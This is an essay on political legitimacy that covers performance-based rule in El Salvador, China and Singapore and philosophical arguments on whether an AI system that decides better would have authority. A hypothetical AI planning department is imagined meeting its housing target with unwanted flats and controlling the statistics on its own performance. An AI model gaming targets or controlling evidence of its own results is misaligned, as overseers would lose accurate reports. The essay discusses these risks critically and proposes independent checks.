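Swedish opinion seems to support Rothstein. In twenty annual surveys, Swedes had more confidence in the courts, the police, the universities and the central bank, whose leaders they don't elect, than in parliament, political parties and city councils. Rothstein also points to permanent minorities, who can never hope to win a national election. Swedish speakers make up about 6% of Finland's population, yet they trust its political parties more than the Finnish-speaking majority does.

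He adds a case in which voters were glad to have been overruled. In a 1955 referendum, 82.9% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to switch to the right anyway, and the change was very popular. But the members of parliament who overruled the voters still had to face them at the next election, so the case is a success for representative government and only a weak argument for doing without elections.

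Croatia is Rothstein's main example of legitimacy collapsing. Serbs made up about 11% of the population in 1990, as the republic moved towards independence from Yugoslavia. Their most important leader, Jovan Rašković, accepted a sovereign Croatian state and asked for equal status and autonomy, including Serbian schools and newspapers. The newly elected nationalist government refused. It downgraded Serbs to a national minority in the constitution, dismissed them from public jobs and failed to protect them from attacks. It also introduced a certificate of Croatian origin, which people needed for a passport, medical cover or a pension. According to Rothstein, it was only after this that Serbs turned to leaders who wanted to secede by force.

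The Croatian case is good evidence that winning an election doesn't make a government legitimate to people it persecutes. It is weaker evidence that a say hardly matters, because the autonomy Rašković asked for would have given the Serbs a say over their own affairs. Rothstein admits that he relied on secondary sources and that propaganda from Belgrade might have defeated the moderates anyway.

The Swedish surveys have a similar problem. People can have confidence in a surgeon or a central banker without thinking that either has a right to rule them, and Sweden's appointed officials work under laws passed by an elected parliament. Rothstein warns that low confidence in a parliament may reflect healthy scepticism or dislike of the current majority. He also considers elections indispensable to a legitimate system and objects only to treating them as its main basis.

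His use of "output" is also easy to misread. He includes how officials treat people, which Scharpf would place largely in the negative half of output and Schmidt in throughput. His argument therefore gives little support to rulers who offer only results.

### What people would charge to give up elections

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) made people choose between elections and a better life, which none of the research above did. Their study, *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies varied at random in six ways: whether people chose the national government in free elections, whether there was a public health system, whether effort counted for more than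 connections, how unequal incomes were, how rich the country was and how much the respondent would earn.

Because the features varied independently, the researchers could separate their effects. Free elections raised the chance that a respondent chose a society by about 40 percentage points in Brazil and France and by more than 50 in the United States. To calculate the pay rise that would compensate for losing elections, the researchers divided the effect of elections on the ratings by the effect of personal income. They did the same for the other features. The table gives each amount as a percentage of the country's average income.

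| Feature given up | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health system | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Effort counting for more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| A more equal society | 2% | 40% | 1% |

Someone on an average income would therefore need about 2.7 times that income in Brazil, 3.4 times in France and 3.2 times in the United States. No realistic improvement in administration, by people or machines, would raise incomes that much in a few years.

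These prices are uncertain. The incomes on offer ran only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so nobody was asked to consider tripling their income. The researchers assumed that each extra dollar would go on mattering as much as the last. If extra money matters less as people get richer, the true price is higher. But it could also be lower, because people may turn down imaginary money more easily than real money.

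Although respondents valued elections on average, the model predicted that about a quarter would prefer a society without elections to an otherwise identical one with them, most of them only weakly. Benefits other than income could also sway people. In France, a slight majority would prefer an unelected government if it offered a public health system and rewarded effort over connections while the elected one did neither. Brazilians would also need more equality and triple the income, and Americans would need more still.

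People may place a high value on elections without valuing them for themselves. Adserà and colleagues held constant the effects of elections on income, health care and the other features listed in their survey, which rules out some practical reasons for wanting elections. But a respondent could still worry that an unelected government would jail her brother or start a war. She may value elections so highly because they protect against dangers the survey left out, and she might accept another safeguard if she trusted it.

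### El Salvador under Bukele

Safety from crime, which was also not among the six features, has mattered more than anything else in El Salvador. For years, gangs controlled neighbourhoods across the country and extorted residents, who could be killed for crossing from one gang's territory into another's. Nayib Bukele won the presidency in 2019. In March 2022, after a surge in gang killings, his government declared a state of exception that suspended due process guarantees. By the official count, the murder rate fell from over 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to under 2 in 2024, although much of the fall came before the state of exception.

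Bukele and his party removed most of the limits on his power. In 2021 the legislature dismissed the judges of the constitutional court, and their replacements ruled that he could run again despite a constitutional ban on consecutive terms. He won re-election in 2024, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. The state of exception is still in force. Muth (2026), in *Latest poll results in El Salvador*, counts more than 93,000 arrests under it and notes documented reports of torture and deaths in overcrowded prisons. One mass trial, which began in December 2026, has 564 defendants.

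A CID Gallup poll put Bukele's approval among Salvadorans at 94% in October 2026, according to Diario El Mundo's *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población* (2026). Muth describes a poll for the newspaper La Prensa Gráfica in which 88.1% approved and 8.7% disapproved. Better security was by far the main reason people gave for approving, and only 3.1% named arbitrary arrests or a lack of respect for human rights as one of his main failures.

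There are reasons to be careful about treating this as a clear win for results over limits on power. According to Muth, Bukele's approval has been at least 80% throughout his time in office, so it was already high before the mass arrests. People may also hesitate to criticise a government that can arrest them without due process. And approval is higher than electoral support. The Rio Times' *Bukele’s Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll* (2026) reports that 55.1% back his party in the election due on 28 February 2027, while 41.2% name no party. The opposition is hardly an alternative, since each of its candidates was unknown to at least 60% of respondents.

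Salvadorans can judge the improvement in security by walking down the street, but other results are harder to check. In the same poll, 78% thought well of the education system and 61% of healthcare, but Muth points out that the government has removed data on hospital outcomes and educational attainment from its websites. He can't tell whether the services themselves have improved or just the publicity about them. A government that controls the evidence of its performance can keep the approval it gained from good results after those results stop.

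Salvadorans also still have elections, which the respondents in Brazil, France and the United States imagined giving up. Unlike people in China, they can vote for an opposition party. They have accepted the loss of courts, term limits and legal protections that constrain the winner, and so far most of the harm has fallen on other people. Muth writes that almost everyone has a story of a wrongful arrest, but people also remember the gangs vividly, and many are willing to set human rights concerns aside.

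The bargain has held despite some disappointment, since 57.7% of respondents called the cost of living bad or very bad and most of them must still approve of the president. A return of the gangs would test it much more. If Salvadorans then wanted to remove Bukele, they would have to do so without independent courts or term limits.

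## Performance legitimacy in one-party states

Unlike Salvadorans, who can still vote against Nayib Bukele, Chinese citizens can't vote the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) out, so its claim to their obedience can't rest on elections. Many scholars think it rests largely on performance legitimacy, a claim to rule based on results such as growth or order. In *Politics of Legitimacy*, the sociologist Dingxin Zhao distinguishes this from ideological legitimacy, which comes from values the state upholds, and procedural legitimacy, which comes from accepted processes such as competitive elections.

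Scharpf's output legitimacy, which requires rights and accountability as well as results, is part of a moral argument about when people ought to obey. Performance legitimacy, by contrast, describes what rulers claim and what the public believes. A regime that relies on it can change the standard by which it is judged. If growth slows, the regime can start talking about order or national strength, and there is no opposition party to remind people of the original promise.

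### Effective regimes and legitimate ones

In the 1950s the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset asked why some democracies had survived the Great Depression and others hadn't. In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*, Lipset (1959) called a political system effective if it does what most people and powerful groups such as the army expect of a government. He called it legitimate if people believe its institutions are the right ones for their society. Combining the two gives four kinds of regime, shown here with examples from his discussion.

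| | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | The United States, Sweden and Britain in the 1950s | Well-established democracies during the Depression |
| **Not legitimate** | Germany and Austria in the late 1920s | Hungary and East Germany in the 1950s, which relied on force |

The Depression made governments everywhere less effective. Countries whose institutions were legitimate stayed democratic, while Germany and Austria became dictatorships. Important parts of the German army, civil service and aristocracy had rejected the Weimar Republic because its values and symbols conflicted with their own, and good administration had not won them over. Lipset thought that in the short run an effective but illegitimate system, such as a well-governed colony, was less stable than a legitimate but ineffective one.

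The scheme's fit with the 1930s is somewhat circular, because Lipset partly inferred legitimacy from later events. He took French support for the collaborationist regime after the defeat of 1940 as conclusive proof that French democracy had had little legitimacy. Judging legitimacy this way builds in the finding that illegitimate regimes tend to collapse.

Lipset thought that results could eventually produce legitimacy if a system stayed effective for several generations. David Easton's distinction between specific and diffuse support helps explain what would have to change. Specific support comes from satisfaction with what a government delivers. *Identity, procedures and performance*, a study of how authoritarian regimes justify their rule, uses it to define claims based on performance. Diffuse support is goodwill towards the system itself, which people acquire while growing up or through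 long experience. A farmer who backs the government because her irrigation canal works is giving it specific support. If she still thinks the government has a right to tax her after the canal dries up, she is giving it diffuse support too.

West Germany seems to have made this transition. In *The Third Wave*, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington cites polls from the early 1950s that asked Germans when their country had been best off. The pre-1914 empire got 45%, Nazi rule 42% and the new Federal Republic 2%. By 1970, 81% chose the Federal Republic. The share who thought democracy was the best form of government for Germany rose from 50% in 1953 to 90% in 1972.

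Two decades of growth presumably helped, but Huntington attributes much of the change to younger Germans, educated under the new system, replacing their elders. The German case supports Lipset's idea that legitimacy can grow under an effective government. But because these younger Germans also grew up with free elections and independent courts, the case can't show that good results would have been enough without the vote.

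### How the claim works in China

China has an old tradition of making a ruler's position conditional. Roy (2022), in *The Mandate of Heaven*, traces it to the Zhou dynasty (1046–256 BC), which overthrew the Shang and justified this by claiming that a divine force called Heaven approved only one valid ruler. Later generations took floods and famines as signs that a dynasty had lost this approval, which is why Weber's Chinese emperor might have to do public penance after a drought. The doctrine gave emperors a reason to store grain and repair dykes, but it was flawed as a test of rightful rule because any rebel who won could claim that Heaven had been on his side.

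The Politic's *Performance Legitimacy*, which draws on the political scientist Yuchao Zhu, traces the CCP's original claim to legitimacy to Marxism and the public's acceptance of the revolution, rather than to results. A famine that killed tens of millions and a decade of political persecution had badly damaged that claim by the time Mao Zedong died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping began to open the economy to markets in 1978, and output then grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades. A family that had queued for rationed cooking oil might now own a flat and a car, and the party could take credit for this even among people who did not believe in Marxism.

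*Performance Legitimacy, State Autonomy and China's Economic Miracle*, an article that Zhao co-wrote, explains how the party kept this up. It emphasises the state's capacity to change policies that have bad side effects, rather than any one good policy. A regime that depends on results has a strong reason to abandon what isn't working, but it may be slow to find out. The government defended its Covid lockdowns for nearly three years, then dropped most of them in December 2022, within weeks of protests in several cities.

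The leadership in Beijing also needs officials in thousands of cities and counties to produce results, so higher levels of government set them targets for matters such as growth and public order, and promote those who appear to do well. FPRI (2024), an American foreign policy institute, describes several weaknesses in this system. The targets specify outcomes but leave officials free to choose their tactics. Superiors often decide on promotions without accurate information, and the system does less to motivate lower officials who have no prospect of promotion out of their home province.

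Suppose a county leader has three years to raise output before she comes up for promotion. She could help local firms find new customers, but that might take five years to raise output. Or she could borrow money to build an industrial park. The construction will count as output, though the park may stand empty after she has moved on. If her superiors look only at the growth figures, she has a strong incentive to build the park.

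The arrangement also gives the national leadership someone to blame. In the 2015 Asian Barometer Survey, 86.7% of Chinese respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government, but only 63.7% had as much in local government. People deal with the local officials who demolish houses and refuse permits, and Beijing announces the campaigns to punish those officials. After the first outbreak of Covid, for example, the central leadership replaced the party chiefs of Wuhan and Hubei province. Such dismissals can protect the centre's reputation even when its own targets caused the problem.

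### Singapore puts its results to a vote

The People's Action Party (PAP), which has governed Singapore since 1959, has also based its claim to rule on results, including public housing, safety and one of the highest average incomes in the world. But Singapore is a dominant-party state rather than a one-party state, because opposition parties can compete and voters have a secret ballot. The competition is uneven because a committee that answers to the prime minister draws the constituencies, and PAP leaders have won large defamation suits against opponents.

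An election that favors the ruling party can still warn it of discontent. In 2011, amid anger over housing costs and immigration, the PAP's share of the vote fell to about 60%, its lowest since independence. It still won 81 of the 87 elected seats, but the government cut ministers' pay, built more flats and tightened immigration. Voters withdrew some of their specific support and got a response without changing the government, let alone overthrowing the state. The CCP has to look for such warnings in petitions, protests and surveys.

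Economic trouble doesn't always hurt Singapore's People's Action Party (PAP). Its vote fell from about 70% to 61% in 2020, during the pandemic recession, but rose to nearly 66% in May 2025, just after the government had cut its growth forecast because of new American tariffs. One plausible reason is that voters in a crisis may expect a party with a long record to cope better than an untested opposition. That support still depends on results, but on decades of them, so one bad year need not destroy it.

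### What surveys in China measure

The Ash Center for Democratic Governance at Harvard ran eight surveys in China between 2003 and 2016, interviewing more than 31,000 people face to face. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86% to 93%, levels few elected governments ever reach. Satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 44% to 70%.

Even if everyone answered honestly, such surveys would not establish that the CCP is legitimate. The political scientist Elizabeth Perry, in *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, points out that people can approve of their leaders and their leaders' programmes without believing the regime has a moral right to rule. Satisfaction is closer to specific support than to a sense of obligation.

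There is also good reason to doubt that everyone answers honestly, since respondents may wonder who else will read their answers. According to China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, researchers have run political surveys in China since the 1980s and still do, although the climate has become more restrictive under Xi Jinping.

Researchers use list experiments to try to measure opinions that people may hide when asked directly. They divide respondents into two groups at random. One group sees three harmless statements, and each person reports how many they agree with, but not which. The other group does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for Xi Jinping. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.7 implies that about 70% agree with the sensitive statement. The researchers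 usually can't tell what any particular person thinks.

Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects results from several teams. One of them, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people, and balanced the sample to match the census on age, gender, income and province. Everyone answered direct questions first and then the same questions as list experiments.

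| Statement | Agreement when asked directly | List experiment estimate |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | About 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90–94% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

Fear of protesting showed a similar gap. In June, 64% said directly that they would not protest against the government, and only 8% of those cited fear of the consequences. The list experiments estimated that nearly 40% of all respondents stayed away from protest out of fear. When another team used the method in Russia, support for Vladimir Putin was only 7 percentage points lower than in direct questioning, at 80% rather than 87%.

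Ethnic minorities' responses provide some of the best evidence that fear distorts the direct answers. When asked directly, they expressed more support for Xi than the Han majority did, although the state represses them more. In the list experiments, their support was about 20 points lower than Han support.

List experiments can go wrong too. Respondents who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four. That difference of 0.5 pulls the estimate towards 50% whatever the public thinks, which could make a popular government look less popular than it is. Carter and colleagues dropped the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and their results barely changed when they also excluded people who seemed inattentive. They regard their figures as upper limits because some respondents may have worried about online surveillance even when answering indirectly.

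Most other list experiments have also found less support than direct questions do. Hickel reports estimates of 62% trust in national leaders from Li, Shi and Zhu (2018), 66% confidence in the national government from Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (2018), based on four online list experiments, and 77% support for central government and 67% for local government from Nicholson and Huang (2022). The 10-point gap between central and local government in Nicholson and Huang is less than half the gap in the Asian Barometer. The surveys differ in other ways, but the central government's apparent advantage may be partly due to people feeling safer criticising local officials than national leaders.

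The exception is Wenfang Tang, who found a drop of only 4 points in a 2013 survey. But the interviews were in person, where respondents sometimes count on their fingers, and some of the harmless statements were about habits that others could check.

Other evidence counts against widespread lying. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) mentions experiments in which Chinese respondents gave no more politically correct answers when told that the CCP was connected with the survey. This evidence is limited, because people who already assume the party can read every survey have no reason to change their answers when told of the connection.

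The most reasonable estimate is that around two-thirds of Chinese citizens supported the national leadership at the time of these surveys, which is still a large majority but less than nine in ten. The party seems to have won a good deal of real support and frightened many other people into claiming to support it.

### Support as growth slowed

Carter and colleagues did their surveys before China's property market began to slump in 2021. Official economic growth has since fallen to around 5% a year, about half the rate of the 2000s, and many families' homes, their main asset, have lost value.

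*Getting Ahead in Today's China* (Alisky, Rozelle and Whyte, 2025) compares national surveys from 2004 to 2023 and finds that people in China have become gloomier. In 2014 about three-quarters of respondents said their family was better off than five years earlier, but by 2023 fewer than two in five did. The share who agreed that effort is always rewarded fell from over 60% to under 30%. Respondents had also become more likely to blame poverty on unequal opportunities and an unfair economic system than on a lack of ability or effort.

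Protests have also become more common. The China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organisation Freedom House, counted about 45% more protests in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. In many, workers demanded unpaid wages. Such protesters are often asking the state to enforce its own laws against an employer, which suggests that they still expect it to act.

It is much less clear that support for the party itself has fallen. People who lose faith in their prospects may blame a developer or the mayor, or decide that any other government would do worse. If Easton is right, specific support should fall first, and the slowdown will show how much diffuse support the party has built up since 1978. A few years of 5% growth are only a mild test, because most governments would welcome that rate.

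### Huntington's dilemma

Huntington expected regimes like China's to be in trouble whether or not they performed well. *Democracy's Third Wave* (Huntington, 1991), a study of the many countries that became democratic between 1974 and 1990, argued that authoritarian regimes had come to depend on successful performance because democratic values were so widely accepted. They then lost their performance legitimacy through economic and sometimes military failure. Argentina's military government, for example, presided over an economic crisis, lost the Falklands War in 1982 and was out of power by the end of 1983.

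Success can weaken a regime too. *Democracy's Third Wave* lists the economic growth of the 1960s as another cause of democratisation, since it raised living standards and education and enlarged the urban middle class. People with secure jobs and university degrees tend to want things that a dictatorship finds hard to provide, such as honest courts and a say in decisions. In South Korea, incomes rose greatly under authoritarian governments, and in 1987 office workers joined students in the streets to demand direct presidential elections. A regime can also lose its justification by solving the problem it claimed to be needed for. After a military government defeats a guerrilla movement, for example, voters may see less reason for generals to stay in power.

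Democracy Digest's *Dictators dual dilemma* (2020) reports that Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, found a cultural form of this dilemma in surveys of 14 Asian countries between 2001 and 2016. In all but two countries, people with traditional values tended to regard their government as more legitimate, whether it was democratic or authoritarian. People with liberal-democratic values tended to be more critical. According to Inquirer's *The dictator's two dilemmas*, Nathan concludes that governments modernise to perform well, which then erodes the traditional values that support them.

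This may take a very long time in China, if it happens at all. Carter and colleagues found that college-educated respondents were 10 to 20 points more supportive of the regime than people who had only finished early middle school. The college-educated may have been taught to support it at school, or they may appreciate a job market that has favoured them. Either way, education has not yet had the effect that Huntington and Nathan would predict.

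Democracies can escape the dilemma because voters can dismiss a government and keep the system. Spain's unemployment averaged about 3% and its economy grew by about 7% a year in the last years of Francisco Franco's dictatorship, but unemployment rose to 20% and growth fell below 2% in the early years of democracy. If Spaniards had judged democracy by its economic results, they would have given up on it. In 1980 and 1981, more of them doubted than believed that democracy could solve the country's problems. They voted the Socialists into office in 1982, and by 1983, 60% were confident that democracy could solve those problems. Still, the share who thought democracy was the best system for Spain never fell below 69%, and it reached 85% in 1983.

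Huntington concluded that democracy becomes secure when people learn that it solves the problem of tyranny but not necessarily any other. He was too optimistic about Venezuela, where voters in 1983 were unhappy with their governments but still committed to elections. After another decade of economic decline, Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in 1992, became a popular hero and won the presidency in 1998. He and his successor then dismantled much of the democratic system. Elections can protect a democracy from the effects of poor performance for years, but perhaps not for decades.

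### How regimes survive failure

Dictatorships have survived much worse failures than an economic slowdown. North Korea's rulers stayed in power through a famine in the 1990s, and Cuba's stayed in power when the country lost about a third of its output after Soviet aid stopped. The CCP survived the famine of 1959–61.

Few regimes rely on legitimacy alone. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, argues that autocracies last through a combination of legitimation, repression and co-optation. Co-optation means giving powerful or useful people a stake in the regime, usually through jobs and privileges. A government that can no longer offer growth to everyone may still be able to reward its generals and arrest protest organisers.

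China uses both methods. The list experiments suggest that fear keeps about two in five citizens from protesting. The party has about 100 million members, and membership helps people get ahead in government and state companies. Members were about 10 points more supportive than other respondents, though people who already like the party are more likely to join it.

A government that controls information can soften the effects of a failure without correcting it. Youth unemployment in Chinese cities reached a record 21.3% in June 2023. The statistics office then stopped publishing the figure, and resumed six months later with a new method that excluded students and produced a lower rate. Hiding bad news works better when people can't see how many others are affected. A graduate who can't find work may believe she is an exception if the government hides the national rate, but everyone in a locked-down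 city knows about the lockdown.

Nationalism can turn hardship into a reason for loyalty, especially when a foreign government has helped to cause it. American tariffs let Chinese leaders blame the United States for some of the country's economic troubles in 2025. But nationalism can also commit rulers to fights that their citizens don't want. China Leadership Monitor describes Chinese opinion on Taiwan as divided, with only a small majority in favour of military intervention.

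In *Xi Jinping's search for legitimacy*, Lizzi Lee interviews the Yale law professor Taisu Zhang, who sees Beijing shifting the basis of its legitimacy from performance towards legality. Officials who apply published rules consistently can claim to be acting properly even when the economy is doing badly. This resembles Weber's legal ground for authority, but its effect is limited while the party controls the courts and can change the rules when they become inconvenient.

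All these methods make it risky to treat a regime's survival as evidence that its people think it is legitimate. They may be loyal, but they may also be afraid, dependent on a state salary or unaware of how many others are unhappy. In that last case, support can vanish quickly, because each person who protests shows the rest that they are not alone.

### An AI-run body without police or propaganda

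Suppose a city lets an AI system decide every planning application. The system has no police, no propaganda office and no jobs to give its supporters. It approves good projects in days instead of months, and rents start to fall.

Such a body could change course quickly once a policy had failed, which is the main strength Zhao attributes to the Chinese state. It would also have no ambitious county leaders padding their figures. But a system that pursues a target for new homes might still approve thousands of tiny flats that nobody wants to live in, for much the same reason that the county leader built her industrial park. Somebody outside the system would therefore have to inspect the homes it approved.

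The AI system's approval ratings would be easier to trust than Beijing's, since residents would have little reason to fear it. But its support would be easier to lose, because if rents rose again, it could not arrest its critics, appeal to patriotism or rely on a class of people who owed it their careers. It could not pass the blame downwards either, and the mayor could blame it for failures and take credit for its successes, as Beijing does with local governments. Residents would also get used to fast decisions and falling rents, and start to complain about whatever the system still did badly.

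In Lipset's scheme, this planning department would begin as effective but not legitimate, like the well-governed colony. It might gain legitimacy from an elected council. It might also earn diffuse support of its own after decades of good service, once most residents had grown up with it. The West German case differs, though, because the young people who came to support the republic could vote its governments out.

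Control of information would be easier for the system to acquire than any of the other means by which autocracies survive failure. If the system compiled the city's housing statistics as well as deciding the applications, residents could see their own rent going up but would have to rely on the system's figures for everyone else's. The city could prevent this by having a separate office, with its own staff and data, publish the statistics.

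## Whether better decisions give a right to rule

Suppose the separate statistics office confirms that the AI planning department really does decide better than the officials it replaced. Whether this gives the department a right to decide is a question of normative legitimacy, and the case for saying yes runs like this:

1. An AI system decides some matter better than you do, judged by the reasons that apply to you.
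2. You would act on those reasons better by following the system than by judging for yourself.
3. Anyone or anything that passes this test has authority over you in that matter.
4. So the AI system has authority over you in that matter.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. A system can make better decisions than you even when following it wouldn't help you. For instance, it may know the safest way out of a burning building, but its instructions may reach you garbled. Most philosophers would grant that some AI system could overcome such practical problems. They disagree about whether passing the test is enough to give a system authority.

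### Raz's service conception

The test comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people it directs by helping them do what they already had reason to do. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, breaks the theory into three claims.

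Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. If two neighbours take a quarrel over a fence to an arbitrator, she should consider where the boundary runs and what the fence would cost, and ignore her own interests. These reasons needn't be selfish. You have reason to help pay for the local hospital even if you never fall ill.

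The test in the argument above comes from the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, a person has authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces your own judgement about what to do, rather than being one more consideration to weigh. An example helps explain why. Suppose a doctor and a dosing system each choose between two doses in 100 cases. The doctor picks the right one 80 times and the system 95 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about 23 cases, and the system will be right in 19 of those. A doctor who always follows the system gets 95 right. If she overrides it whenever they disagree, she gets 80. If she overrides it in only some of those cases, she will land in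 between, unless she can tell which four she is right about. Raz makes an exception for clear mistakes that a person can spot without reconsidering the whole question, such as a dose a thousand times the usual one.

Raz also holds that an authority, however expert, can bind you only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for yourself. Kirby calls this the independence condition in *The Service Conception*. A matchmaking program might pick a better husband for you than you would, but it would have no authority over whom you marry.

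On this theory, authority varies from person to person and from topic to topic. In Raz's example, a pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, although her neighbours are.

### Drug doses, tax law and a constitution

An AI system best meets Raz's conditions when it sets drug doses. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose varies a lot between people, and too much can cause fatal bleeding. If patients who follow a dosing system have fewer clots and fewer bleeds than patients who follow their own hunches, the system passes Raz's test for them. Hardly anyone values choosing her own dose for its own sake. So the system has authority over the dose, in the sense that the patient ought to take what it prescribes. It doesn't follow that anyone may force her to take it, or that the system can decide whether she takes warfarin at all. An old man who would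 rather risk a stroke than spend his last years having blood tests may be choosing badly, but he seems entitled to make that choice.

In tax, an AI system's authority depends on which job it does. Working out what you owe under the existing code takes expertise, and a system that makes fewer mistakes than you do easily passes the test. But that gives it roughly the standing of a good accountant. You owe the money because a legislature passed a law, and the system only calculates the amount.

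Writing the tax code is much harder. You have reason to pay a fair share towards roads and hospitals, but you can't work out that share alone, and paying achieves little unless other people pay too. Raz thinks that solving such problems is a large part of what governments are for, and that only a body people actually follow can do it. An AI system might design the best possible tax code, but if everybody else still uses the old one, you won't fund a hospital by following the new one alone. The system would have no authority over taxpayers until some institution with real power adopted its code.

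A further problem with taxes is that people disagree about what is fair. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that an expert has authority only if following her makes up for some difficulty people have in acting on their reasons. Following her is no help if identifying what she requires is as hard as working out the answer. He thinks that in a country with many competing outlooks, citizens will usually either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. A pensioner and the founder of a software company might each do well to follow a tax adviser, but not the same one. No expert would then have the general authority over everyone that a government claims.

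A constitution settles who makes the laws and which rights a majority can't touch. Many people think a nation should decide these things for itself even if it decides them worse, as a person should choose her own spouse. It would be natural to apply Raz's independence condition here, but he framed it for individuals. An individual citizen of a large country decides almost nothing about its constitution, so it isn't obvious that casting one vote among fifty million counts as deciding for herself.

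The normal justification thesis may be the wrong test of legitimacy. Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that it doesn't capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. Two countries could have identical constitutions, the first written by an elected convention and approved by voters, the second written by an AI system and put into force by the army. If citizens of both countries comply equally well with the reasons that apply to them, the two constitutions have the same standing under the thesis. Anyone who thinks the second country lacks something the first has must explain the difference on other grounds.

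### Arneson's case for judging by results

The American philosopher Richard Arneson would deny that the second country must be missing anything. He argues that a vote is a small share of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power for its own sake. Parents have power over a child because the child needs looking after, and they can lose it if they do enough harm. Similarly, he thinks a political system is justified if it produces morally better results in the long run than any feasible alternative, with people's rights included among the results. Democracy may well meet this standard, in which case its results justify it.

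This instrumentalist view fits some widely held opinions better than the belief that voting is valuable in itself. Most people accept unelected judges, and most think a majority does wrong when it votes to persecute a minority, even if the count is fair. The view is also more favourable to AI rule than Raz's, because it recognises no political right to make worse decisions.

Yet an AI-run government would still have a hard time meeting Arneson's standard, because one feasible alternative is an elected council that uses the same AI system as an adviser. The relevant comparison is with that council, even though the gap between AI and unaided officials may be huge. The council would take much of the good advice, so handing over power would improve results only when the council wrongly rejects advice, and would make them worse when it rightly does so. It would also remove the safeguard of elections,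 which matters a great deal to a theory about long-run results.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, applies a similar limit from a democratic standpoint. He accepts that a good enough end could make undemocratic means permissible, though some moral objection to them would remain. But this holds only when no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable.

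How a government decides can also affect what it is able to do. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, points out that a poorer choice from a better set of options may be better than the best choice from a worse set. In the valley that floods every few years, farmers might give up land for a levee their own council had approved, but refuse to give it to a machine. The council might then choose the second-best of the plans that use the land and still protect the valley better than the machine, which has to choose among plans that don't use it. An instrumentalist should then want the council to decide, even though the machine is the better judge of levees.

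### Being right and being boss

Unlike the arguments above, Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) challenges the idea that results are what count. Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which these are. But he calls it the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that those people should rule. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund thinks the doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

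Estlund's best example supposes that one religion is true and that its priests know what God wants from politics. If knowledge were enough for a right to rule, those priests could rule everyone, including people who honestly doubt that the priests know anything. Estlund holds that a justification for rule has to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, but many mistaken ones do. An atheist's objection to government by Catholic doctrine can therefore stand even if the pope really does know what God wants.

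Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If only fairness mattered, he argues, we could replace elections with coin flips, which treat everyone equally by giving no one any influence over the outcome. He compares democracy to a jury trial. After a proper trial, a jailer must not free a convicted prisoner even if she believes he is innocent, but the verdict wouldn't bind her if juries decided at random. In his theory, epistemic proceduralism, democratic laws bind people because they come from a procedure that does better than chance and that all qualified points of view can accept. Such laws bind even when they are mistaken, for example by taxing you somewhat too much. A more accurate procedure has no authority if reasonable people can't accept it.

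Estlund defended this view against the economist Bryan Caplan in a 2006 online debate at Cato Unbound. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, he objected that the proposal to give economists more votes lacked a premise connecting expertise with authority. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy.

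The charge of circularity has some force, because the test proves nothing if the only views that count as qualified are those of people who already like elections. Reasonable people also doubt that elections do much better than chance, and if a reasonable doubt is enough to reject rule by experts, it's hard to see why it isn't enough to reject democracy too. Estlund answers that unequal power needs a special justification, because giving experts more power implies that everyone else's judgement is worse, whereas an equal vote implies no such comparison. This seems right, but someone who expects to suffer under bad laws might prefer being judged less competent to living under those laws.

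AI changes this dispute more than either of them could have expected in 2006. It is easy to doubt human experts, since economists disagree with one another and may have picked up the prejudices of their social class. But no reasonable person doubts that a computer plays better chess than she does. If an AI system had a long public record of choosing safer doses or forecasting floods, doubting its competence at those jobs might become unreasonable too, and that would weaken Estlund's objection. It would weaken the objection much less in matters such as abortion or inheritance tax, where people disagree about what a good result would be. Even on doses, the AI's authority would still depend on the patient's consent, as Estlund says a doctor's does.

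### Seeing that one counts as an equal

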